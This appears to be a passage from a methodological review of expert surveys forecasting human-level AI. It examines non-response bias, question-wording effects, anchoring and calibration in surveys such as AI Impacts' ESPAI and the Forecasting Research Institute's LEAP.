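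If a fraction $p$ of the invited people respond, and their average answer differs from the non-respondents' average by $d$, then the bias in the survey average, relative to the average of everyone invited, is $(1-p)d$. Suppose respondents expect HLMI ten years sooner than non-respondents do. At a 15% response rate, the survey average is 8.5 years earlier than it would be if everyone had answered. At 60%, it is four years earlier. Inviting ten times as many people doesn't change the bias if $p$ and $d$ stay the same.

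When most people don't answer a survey, we can't infer much about the whole group's views without assuming something about the non-respondents. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction. The true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, depending on what the non-respondents think. Neither extreme is plausible, but we would need evidence about the non-respondents to rule them out.

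Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether non-respondents held different views. They worried that people who thought human-level machines unlikely, or the whole idea confused, would refuse to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, had refused, writing that "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email. Three answered, and all three expected human-level machines earlier than the mean for their group, the opposite of what Müller and Bostrom had feared. But three answers prove little, and people who agreed to a second request probably didn't share Dreyfus's view of the questionnaire.

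### Tests for bias

Analysts can use public information to compare non-respondents with respondents. For the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues found that non-respondents had been in the field longer (11.1 years on average, against 8.6) and had more citations (about 4,500, against 2,700). Women made up 10% of non-respondents and 5% of respondents. The paper describes these differences as small, although they were statistically significant in its own tests. They may still have had little effect on the forecast, because neither seniority nor citations predicted a respondent's HLMI date.

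The 2023 comparison used random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher, and people educated in Asia were 84% as likely. Zhang and colleagues also found in 2019 that academics were more likely to respond than people in industry.

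A group's low response rate distorts the average only if its members also give different answers. The clearest case for HLMI dates is respondents educated in Asia, who gave earlier dates than the rest. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region was known. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise that share to about 46% and move the average date earlier by less than a year.

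Comparing respondents with non-respondents on characteristics such as country, sector and seniority cannot detect whether opinion affects who responds within each group. Suppose researchers who think human-level AI is a silly topic are half as likely to respond as their colleagues in every country, in industry and academia, and at every level of seniority. The respondents would match the non-respondents on every characteristic the analysts looked up, but the forecast would still be biased.

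AI Impacts therefore also tries to keep people's opinions about AI from influencing who responds. It adopted the $50 payment after a pilot with two random groups of 1,003 researchers. People who take part for the money are less likely to be there because of their views on AI. But the payment may attract some groups more than others, since $50 probably means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer.

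The vague invitation served the same purpose, but it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys. Some critics associate the survey with a particular outlook. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses it alongside effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Researchers who dislike the movement might recognise the names and delete the email. In 2022 Katja Grace sent invitations with various combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Before reminders, every combination got a response rate of 8% or 9%. Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation. The logos could also have changed who responded without changing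 the response rate, if they attracted some people and put off as many others.

People may also open the survey, dislike the questions and leave. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened it left without answering anything. They could see up to three pages, and the third mentioned human extinction. AI Impacts considers the scope for bias here small, and it probably is, since people close surveys for many reasons. In the extreme case where all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share of people giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%.

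In 2023, 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. AI Impacts calculates that even if the missing 5% were the people least worried about extinction, and another 5% of the least worried skipped the question, the median answer would still be 5%. The 2022 median is less certain, because only 73% finished. If the people who dropped out were the least worried, the true median would be the answer at about the 31st percentile of those who stayed. A quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, so the median in this worst case could be well below 5%.

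### Do worried researchers answer more often?

The longest public argument about ESPAI's response rate was in the comments under AI Impacts' forum post on the 2023 results, in January 2024. A commenter who had run surveys argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about risk, and that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. The commenter also noted that some leading medical journals want response rates above 60%, and cited a computer science professor who thought the results didn't match what colleagues said.

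The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied, in the thread *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, by asking how large the bias could be. Suppose 40% of respondents give a high probability of catastrophe, and that people with this view are $k$ times as likely to respond as everyone else. If $q$ is the observed share, the true share is

$$\frac{q}{q + k(1-q)}$$

With $q$ at 40% and $k$ at 3, the true share is about 18%, which Christiano rounded to 20%. He thought a threefold effect was implausibly large for a survey whose invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The largest demographic differences in response were around 1.5-fold, and he expected opinion to have no bigger an effect. That would put the true share between about 30% (if worried people were more likely to respond) and 50% (if they were less likely).

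Christiano's argument supports the conclusion that a large minority of AI researchers take catastrophe seriously, but it gives weaker support to the most quoted result, the median of 5%. Since 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, the true share falls below half once $k$ exceeds about 1.4. An effect of the size Christiano considers realistic could therefore bring the median below 5%.

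In its 2025 methodology FAQ, AI Impacts concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, and that some of them wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But it argues that they are too few to matter, because only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. It also found that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought had a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

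This is good evidence that committed campaigners aren't producing the result. It doesn't rule out a milder effect, in which people who have barely thought about AI risk but find the future of AI exciting or alarming are somewhat more willing to spend 15 minutes on the survey. The FAQ reports this check only for extinction risk. It would also be useful for HLMI dates, and anyone could do it, because AI Impacts publishes the anonymised answers.

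Some people also decline because they object to the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part, and 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. AI Impacts says this could imply that about 10% of non-respondents decline because of their opinions, though it doubts the figure is that high. Twelve volunteers are too few to establish the true share.

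The commenter in the 2024 debate proposed inviting only about 4,000 researchers and offering each $100. If this doubled the response rate to 30%, it would cost less than the roughly $138,000 that AI Impacts spent on payments in 2023. But if respondents and non-respondents differed by ten years, the formula for non-response bias implies that the shift in the average would fall only from 8.5 years to seven. Grace replied that she had tried offering $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate".

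Higher payments might be more useful as a test. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If people who respond only to the larger sum expect HLMI later than the rest, those who still refuse probably do too. Grace's experience with $100 suggests the sum would have to be considerably larger.

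## How the wording of the question changes the answer

A survey's forecast depends on how its designers phrase the question, even if every invited researcher responds. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents asked to name the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by set years gave answers that implied 34 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made the 50% date about 70 years later.

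A *framing effect* is a difference in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its subject. To measure one, survey designers write two versions of a question and randomly assign respondents to them. With several hundred respondents, both groups contain about the same mix of optimists and pessimists, so a large difference between their answers has to come from the wording. Comparing two separate surveys doesn't work as well, because their respondents, dates and definitions usually differ too.

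Some changes of wording have no detectable effect. In 2023, half the people who answered a question about the priority of AI safety research saw an extra example of such research, on bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' answers (1,329 in total, p = 0.56) and pooled them.

Randomly assigning respondents to two versions of a question shows how much the answers differ, but not which version's answers are closer to the truth. If the versions differ in several ways, it also can't show which of those differences changed the answers.

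### Years or probabilities

ESPAI uses two formats for questions about dates. Fixed-years questions ask for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years, such as 20, and fixed-probabilities questions ask how many years it will take for that chance to reach a given level, such as 50%. Both ask for points on the same curve of probability over time, so Grace and colleagues call the formats logically equivalent, apart from the points they sample, but respondents answer them differently. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 50% in 2040 for the 875 people in the fixed-probabilities group and in 2057 for the 837 people in the fixed-years group.

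Curve-fitting is not the main cause of the gap between the two formats, because the gap also appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski reports. Analysts draw a smooth curve through three points, and the two formats supply different points, so the fitting could account for some of the gap. But in the raw answers, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, so about half of that group gave HLMI at least a 50% chance within 20 years. If the format made no difference, the other group's median answer to "how likely is HLMI in 20 years?" would be about 50%. It was 30%, and the median reached 50% only when the question was about 40 years.

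The wording shifted answers in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. AI Impacts had already seen the same pattern in tests on members of the public recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

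The size of the effect varies widely. In 2016 both formats yielded a 50% chance that machines would be able to replace truck drivers within ten years. For replacing AI researchers, the median 50% date was 50 years away, but respondents asked for the chance within 50 years said only 10%. Perhaps respondents had firmer views about truck driving than about their own profession because they had watched companies test self-driving vehicles. But the effect can be large for ordinary jobs too. In 2023 the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that retail sales work would be automatable by 2043, whereas only about 15% of the other group put the 50% date in 2043 or later.

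Nobody knows which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues looked for guidance in the forecasting literature, where psychologists had documented the same effect, but found no clear answer. There is no shared convention to follow either, since psychologists tend to fix the years while earlier AI surveys fixed the probabilities. ESPAI's analysts give the two formats equal weight, which produces the headline forecast of 2047, 24 years after the survey.

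Equal weights are reasonable when there is no basis for preferring one format, but the choice affects the headline date. Using only one format would have given 2040 or 2057, depending on the format, and a third format might give a date outside that range. The published confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty.

The cause is uncertain as well. One possibility is anchoring, in which the numbers printed in a question pull answers towards them.

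### Tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. Both questions set the same standard, that machines do the work better and at lower cost than people, but HLMI applies it to every task and FAOL to every occupation.

| Aggregate forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
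| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues also give 2138 for the last row's 2016 figure. The 50% dates are more than 60 years apart in every round, so the gap isn't noise.

Respondents put HLMI decades before FAOL, but AI Impacts points out that HLMI cannot logically come first, because a machine that can do every task can do all the tasks that make up a job, including coordinating the others. Respondents even put HLMI before the automation of AI research, which is a single occupation. In 2023 the aggregate forecast for HLMI was also earlier than the one for the automation of surgeons' work.

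The raw medians show both wording effects together.

| Question | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 | 40 | 10% |
| FAOL, 2016 | 90 | 0.01% |
| HLMI, 2023 | 20 | 30% |
| FAOL, 2023 | 70 | 2% |

In 2016 the choice between tasks and occupations changed the 20-year probability by a factor of a thousand.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they list several candidates, and the survey's own numbers help to sort them. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science continues without major disruption. If people in the FAOL group expected a war or a collapse of research funding, they would give later dates. Suppose disruption has probability $d$ and always prevents full automation. The chance of automation within 20 years is then $1-d$ times the chance without disruption. Getting from 30% to 2% requires

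$$1-d = \frac{0.02}{0.30} \approx 0.07$$

so respondents would have to think disruption about 93% likely. This treats two group medians as one person's beliefs, so it is only a rough check, but the result is far too high to be plausible. The people who answered on FAOL also gave fairly early dates for truck drivers and retail salespeople, without any assumption about undisrupted science. The missing assumption can explain only a small part of the gap.

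Respondents may also picture different events. Grace and colleagues tested the questions on people and suspect that some think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may take FAOL to mean that employers have replaced their workers, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Both misreadings would make the FAOL dates later, but neither explains why respondents expected the job of AI researcher to be automated after HLMI. That job involves little manual labour, and AI researchers' employers would probably be among the quickest to adopt a machine that could do it.

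A better candidate is the series of questions about particular jobs that precedes the FAOL question and ends with a job that the respondent expects to be among the last automated. In 2016 the median 50% date was 100 years away for that last job and 90 years away for FAOL, which came next. Someone who has just said that machines will need a century to replace, say, a novelist can hardly answer that they will replace everyone in 40 years. Respondents in the HLMI group did not have to name such a job. Thinking through particular jobs might make people too pessimistic about machines, or it might correct a careless answer about "every task", so this doesn't show that the later date is biased.

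ESPAI can't show why answers to its FAOL and HLMI questions differ, because the questions differ in wording, in what comes before them and in what they assume about science. Designers could separate these effects by giving some randomly chosen people the FAOL question on its own and others the HLMI question after the series of questions about jobs. Respondents' comments might also help, since the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) has an optional box after the HLMI question for remarks on how they interpreted it.

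### If the two events are nearly the same

If HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, the survey doesn't give a single date that AI researchers expect. Many respondents seem to form a view while answering, based on what the question brings to mind. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". The wording then accounts for part of the wide spread of answers, so the spread overstates how much researchers disagree.

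Writers who quote only one of the dates usually don't tell the reader that they chose between two. Adamczewski looked at 20 publications that cite the 2023 results. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The later date, for FAOL, is rarely reported, though nothing in the survey suggests it is less accurate. Adamczewski would merge the two sets of answers into one forecast.

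If the events really are different, 2047 is still the wrong number for many of the purposes it is used for. A reader who wants to know when machines could do everyone's job needs the answer to the question about jobs, which was 2116. Grace and colleagues conclude more generally that when seemingly unimportant changes in wording move the answers this much, even the average answer to any one question is a poor guide to the truth.

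### How much has to be automated

Sometimes respondents give different dates because the questions describe different events, and they are right to do so. The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher's team shows how much the dates depend on the level of ability specified in the question.

The team defined human tasks as all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do. Tasks are smaller than jobs, so an AI system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. Respondents forecast when AI could do 50%, 90% and 99% of human tasks at least as well as a typical person. For the two higher levels they answered twice, once for a collection of specialised systems and once for a single system able to do all of those tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI* gives these medians, in years from 2018:

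| Target | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, specialised systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, specialised systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks, one general system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, specialised systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of tasks, one general system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Asking when machines will do 90% of all tasks instead of half adds 15 years to the median date, and asking about 99% adds another 25. Respondents expect the last few tasks to take the longest because they find it hardest to imagine a machine doing them. Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey gave an answer that amounted to "never" for 99% of tasks, compared with five for 50%.

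Gruetzemacher's team counts AI as transformative if it replaces people for at least half of economically useful work. All five targets roughly meet that standard. A journalist could therefore use the same respondents' answers to report that transformative AI will arrive around 2028, 2043 or 2068, depending on the target chosen.

These answers are more consistent than ESPAI's, probably because each person saw every threshold, in rising order, and could make the dates fit together. ESPAI's respondents couldn't do this for HLMI and FAOL because each person answered only one of the two questions. Respondents in this survey also estimated what share of tasks AI could do in five and ten years. The medians were 40% and 60%, so the share would pass half after seven or eight years, close to the ten years in the table.

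Different thresholds may explain part of the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Respondents who read "every task" quickly might take it to mean nearly every task, while those who have just named the hardest job they can think of will probably take "all occupations" literally. In Gruetzemacher's survey, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% pushed the forecast back 25 years, and raising it from 99% to everything could add decades more. Nobody has tested this explanation on ESPAI's respondents, but it would fit the size and direction of the gap.

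Thresholds also complicate comparisons between surveys. Grace and colleagues based their definition of HLMI on Müller and Bostrom's but made it stricter, and expected later dates as a result. In the fixed-probabilities format, which both surveys used, their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2057, compared with 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Some of that difference must come from the definition, but the respondents and the year of the survey had changed too. Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, so AI Impacts warns against comparing its results directly with theirs.

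### LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress led to a long argument in 2025 about whether the answers were probabilities. Panel members read descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also plan and book a family holiday, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

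The members then predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. At first, the Forecasting Research Institute reported the experts' average answers, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, as the probabilities of those scenarios.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote could easily have a 90% chance of winning.

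In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal found that the institute had described three different questions. The main text of its report gave the result as the chance of rapid progress. A footnote described it as the chance that the panel would choose "rapid". The questionnaire asked for the share of the panel that would choose "rapid".

These can have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose, to adapt titotal's example, that a panel member gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to call it rapid. If it doesn't, they expect 20% to do so anyway. The average share they should expect is

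$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%$$

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores forecasts by the square of the error, so the member should give the average, 36%. If it used the plain size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely of the two outcomes. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, especially as this question ran to three and a half pages. At least one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, later said he had misunderstood the question.

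The institute chose this design because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score. A vote by the panel gives a definite result, so the institute can reward the members who predict it well. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the design separates a person's own bias from their judgement of the field. A member who would call any outcome "rapid" can still usefully predict what other experts will think.

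titotal accepted the need for questions that can be scored but replied that one number can't separate the two beliefs. An answer of 50% might come from someone who thinks rapid progress is an even bet and trusts the panel to recognise it. It might also come from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random whatever happens. titotal suggested asking members directly for the chance of each scenario, and then adding a question about the panel's vote that the institute can score.

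In December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It maintained that the error had little effect on its five main findings because each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that one question out of 18 didn't invalidate the report, but pointed out that only a handful of the 18 dealt with AI progress in general. The new wording describes the question correctly, but some members probably answered a different question from the one asked, so it's still unclear what they meant.

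The correction didn't address Bouchard's original complaint, which was about the choice of scenarios. Members had no option for progress slower than the slow scenario, which Bouchard considered far too ambitious as a minimum. Placing it at the bottom of the scale might have led people to treat it as the least they should expect. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, and that adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey. Some people had told the institute that the slow scenario had already happened.

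Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, found the results reassuring. He argued that experts had given the slow scenario only 28%, so they evidently didn't regard it as a high bar. Bouchard answered that nobody can detect a framing effect from one version of a question. If experts had given the slow scenario 95%, defenders could have said that respondents had seen through the framing, so no result would have counted against the design.

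Bouchard is right about this, whatever one thinks of the slow scenario. Before AI Impacts asked about occupations, no one could have found a 70-year gap from the HLMI answers. The institute would need to give a random half of the panel a version with a slower option and compare the answers. Murphy wrote that LEAP includes framing tests and that the institute would publish more about them.

### Percentages and odds

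The largest wording effect in this literature appears in estimates of very small risks. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college-educated members of the public about the risk of human extinction. According to Bouchard, those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100. Those who answered "1 in X", after seeing the odds of rare events such as a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

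The two versions differed in both the unit and the examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. On a percentage scale, 1% already feels small, and few people think of typing 0.00001%. The examples remind people how rare an event can be, but they may also suggest that extinction belongs with events as rare as lightning strikes. It isn't clear which version better captures what respondents believe.

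AI researchers may be less likely to overestimate small risks, because they use probabilities in their work. Grace and colleagues also looked at respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI, and so had more practice with small risks. If inexperience were inflating the estimates, this group should have given lower ones, but its median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about the subject little. This is weak evidence against the inexperience explanation, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject.

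This problem affects short-range answers on FAOL more than forecasts of HLMI dates, which rest mostly on probabilities between 10% and 90%. In 2023 the median respondent gave FAOL a 0% chance within ten years, but someone who typed zero might have meant one in a hundred or one in a million.

ESPAI's estimates of extinction risk are the most vulnerable to wording effects. In 2023, AI Impacts asked random groups the question in three different wordings, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. This agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are reliable than it seems, because all three groups had to answer in percentages.

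## Anchoring and other errors in giving numbers

Few respondents have a probability curve for HLMI in mind when they open a survey. They may feel that it will probably arrive in their lifetime but not soon, but the questionnaire asks for three numbers. People in this position often start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it until the result seems reasonable. They tend to stop adjusting too early, which leaves the answer too close to the starting number, an error psychologists call *anchoring*.

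### The evidence for anchoring

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known experiment on anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Participants then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25% for the group that saw 10 and 45% for the group that saw 65, so the difference between the estimates was about 36% of the difference between the anchors. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

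People can also anchor on their own unfinished calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in rising order. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. The median estimate was 2,250 for the falling order and 512 for the rising order. The correct answer is 40,320.

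The basic effect replicates well. In the 2014 Many Labs project, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 13 psychology experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and anchoring gave some of the strongest results. Participants in the anchoring experiments had to compare a quantity with a number before estimating it, as in the wheel experiment. Numbers that merely appear nearby seem to matter much less. In 2020, David Shanks and colleagues looked for that effect in people's estimates of prices and didn't find it.

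Anchoring affects experts too. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale gave estate agents different asking prices for the same house, then had them tour it and value it. About 41% of the difference in asking price carried over into the agents' valuations, compared with 48% for business students, and the agents denied that the price had influenced them. An asking price contains some information about a house's value, but irrelevant numbers can also influence experts. Birte Englich and colleagues (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. The average sentence was about five months after a roll of 3 and eight months after a roll of 9.

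Estate agents get far more practice at valuing houses than AI researchers get at predicting when HLMI will arrive, so there is little reason to expect the researchers to resist anchors better.

### Possible anchors in AI surveys

| Possible anchor | Where respondents meet it | Test on AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Years or probabilities printed in the question | ESPAI's questions about dates | Partial: ESPAI compares its two formats, but not different years within a format |
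| Their own earlier answers | ESPAI's questions on occupations, which come before FAOL | None: everyone on that path gets the same order |
| Present-day figures given as background | LEAP | None in the report on its first three rounds |
| Published medians and well-known forecasts | The news, earlier surveys, results sent to LEAP members | None known |

Respondents to the fixed-years HLMI question see the numbers 10, 20 and 40 and could anchor on them. This would make their forecasts earlier if they anchored on the 10 and later if they anchored on the 40, so anchoring may not explain the gap between the 17-year and 34-year forecasts. AI Impacts could test for anchoring by showing some respondents 10, 20 and 40 and others 25, 50 and 100.

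Tversky and Kahneman had compared much the same two formats in 1974. One group gave values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, choosing each value so that the truth had a 10% chance of lying beyond it. A second group saw the median values and gave the odds against the truth lying beyond them. If the format made no difference, the second group would have said 9 to 1, but its median answer was 3 to 1. The first group's probabilities were too low, since events it put at 10% happened 24% of the time. The second group's were too high, since events it put at 34% on average happened 26% of the time. These opposite errors give some support to ESPAI's practice of averaging its formats, though the errors may not offset each other for HLMI.

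Their explanation was that people who give odds start from even chances or from the value they are shown. Starting from even chances can't explain ESPAI's gap, because it would have pulled the fixed-years group's 20-year answer towards 50%, and that group's median was only 30%.

A better explanation may be that respondents anchor on their own first answer, as the students did with the product. In the fixed-probabilities format, the lowest box is for the number of years until HLMI has a 10% chance, and the answer is usually small. A respondent who works upwards from it and stops too soon will put the 50% date too early. In the fixed-years format, the lowest box is for the chance of HLMI within ten years, and the answer is usually a small percentage. A respondent who makes the same mistake here will give later probabilities that are too low, which puts the 50% date too late. Together, these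 errors would produce a gap in the same direction as the one ESPAI finds. This is only an inference, but AI Impacts could test it by asking half the respondents for the highest number first.

Anchoring may also make HLMI dates too early in both formats. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in which people could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times running from a bag that was 90% red. Most chose the seven draws, although the chance of success was 48%, compared with 50% for the single draw. People seem to start from the 90% and adjust too little. HLMI similarly requires machines to be able to do every task, so someone who starts from a typical task and allows too little for the hardest ones will give too early a date. For FAOL, anchoring on the preceding question, about one of the last jobs to be automated, would instead make dates later.

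LEAP gives its members a present-day figure for many questions. The figure is useful, but it can also act as an anchor, especially if it is wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that members who forecast the share of US working hours assisted by generative AI saw a baseline of 2%. The economists who produced that figure later revised their work, and their new range has a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030. If members forecast by multiplying the baseline, they expected a ninefold rise, which would have given 37% from a baseline of 4.1%. If they estimated the 2030 share directly, the baseline may have made no difference. The institute could test these explanations by showing each figure to a random half of the panel.

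Published forecasts are harder to study because researchers see them outside the survey. By 2023 a respondent could have read ESPAI's earlier medians or the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, which was then 2039 for general AI. LEAP members also see their panel's results. Moving towards the median of a well-informed group is often sensible, unlike moving towards a number on a wheel. But when everyone moves towards the same date, their errors become more alike, which makes averaging their forecasts less useful.

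### Ranges that are too narrow

When people give a range for an unknown quantity, the truth falls outside it too often. Tversky and Kahneman reported that ranges meant to contain the truth 98% of the time missed it in about 30% of cases. In *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014), M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has spent decades eliciting expert judgements, summarises 21 studies with more than 8,000 such questions and finds the same pattern. Physicists have also published error bars for the speed of light that later measurements showed to be too small.

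Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that the ranges people gave were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Suppose an AI researcher puts the 10% date for HLMI ten years away and the 90% date 40 years away. If that 30-year range is only 40% as wide as it should be, the correct range is 75 years. The 10% date can move at most ten years earlier, because HLMI can't arrive in the past, so the 90% date would have to be at least 75 years away.

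Experts give narrow ranges partly because they consider too few of the things that could happen. Savage and colleagues (2021) briefed some technology forecasters on the policies, economic conditions and social factors that might affect a technology. These forecasters gave wider ranges than those who weren't briefed. AI researchers know least about these factors, and ESPAI doesn't brief its respondents on them.

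### Round numbers and impossible answers

Most people answer in round numbers. ESPAI's raw medians for a 50% chance of HLMI or FAOL were 20, 40, 70 and 90 years. Rounding a belief of 28 years to 30 matters little in a large sample, because other people round down. But a raw median of round numbers can stay the same while opinions shift, then jump by ten years. People also tend to repeat a round number of years. Someone who answered "20 years" in both 2022 and 2023 moved their forecast from 2042 to 2043, probably without meaning to.

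Rounding probabilities also loses information. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) found that rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to a few broad categories made them less accurate. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999) showed that some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. In the fixed-years format, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, so some respondents may have answered 50% because they had no view.

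Other answers are impossible. Grace and colleagues report that 206 of the 2,752 respondents (7%) to the 2023 ESPAI said at least once that an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. These respondents gave 555 impossible answers, 3% of the total. In 2022, 5% of respondents gave impossible answers, which made up 2% of the total. The general public may not do much worse. In an online experiment reported in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), 72 of 1,479 participants (5%) gave impossible ranges on at least two of ten questions.

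ESPAI's analysts discard these answers, but a related mistake is harder to catch. Some respondents seem to think their three probabilities should add up to 100%. A person who enters 20%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years may mean a 20% chance in the first decade, 30% in the second and 50% in the two decades after that. The correct entries would be 20%, 50% and 100%. The analysts removed 117 answers that added up to 100%, but only from people who had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. Answers from people who made the mistake but always gave rising probabilities are still in the data. The mistake makes the forecast dates too late and is easiest to make when the boxes ask for percentages, so it may add a little to the gap between the formats.

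LEAP's software rejects most impossible answers as members enter them, which gives a confused member a chance to notice the mistake. Murphy and colleagues had to adjust or exclude fewer than 1% of forecasts. The check can't distinguish a member whose belief has become clearer from one who only changed the answer so that the software would accept it.

### Training, and asking for extremes first

Statisticians and risk analysts have developed more careful ways to ask, such as the Sheffield elicitation framework, which Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley designed for small groups of experts. A facilitator first trains the experts to express beliefs as probabilities, using practice questions, and gives everyone the same summary of the evidence. Each expert then privately states the lowest and highest plausible values, and only then gives a median, followed by the values that divide each half of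 the range into two equally likely parts. The facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group. The experts discuss why they differ, then agree on a curve that represents what an impartial observer might reasonably believe after hearing the discussion.

Asking for the extremes before the best guess helps guard against anchoring, because an expert who starts with a best guess may not move far enough from it when setting the extremes. For HLMI, the facilitator would first ask how soon it could possibly happen and how long it could possibly take, with reasons for each.

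The evidence is mixed on whether people should give a range before a best guess. Richard Block and David Harper tested the theory behind this order in 1991 and found that people who wrote down a best guess before giving a range were, if anything, less overconfident. Soll and Klayman got wider ranges by asking for the low and high ends separately, perhaps because each question makes people search for different reasons. Thinking hard about each extreme may therefore matter more than doing so before giving a best guess.

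Training has better support. In forecasting tournaments funded by US intelligence agencies, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of four years. Those questions resolved within months, so the tournaments don't show whether training helps with questions about 2050. Little direct evidence exists on the accuracy of the Sheffield framework as a whole either, because organisations mostly use it when nobody will know the true value for a long time.

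### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke's *classical model* is a way to test which experts are good at giving ranges. Alongside the real questions, experts answer perhaps ten or twenty test questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each test question, an expert gives a median and two other values, one that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below and one that they think it has a 95% chance of falling below. These three values create four intervals, and if the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

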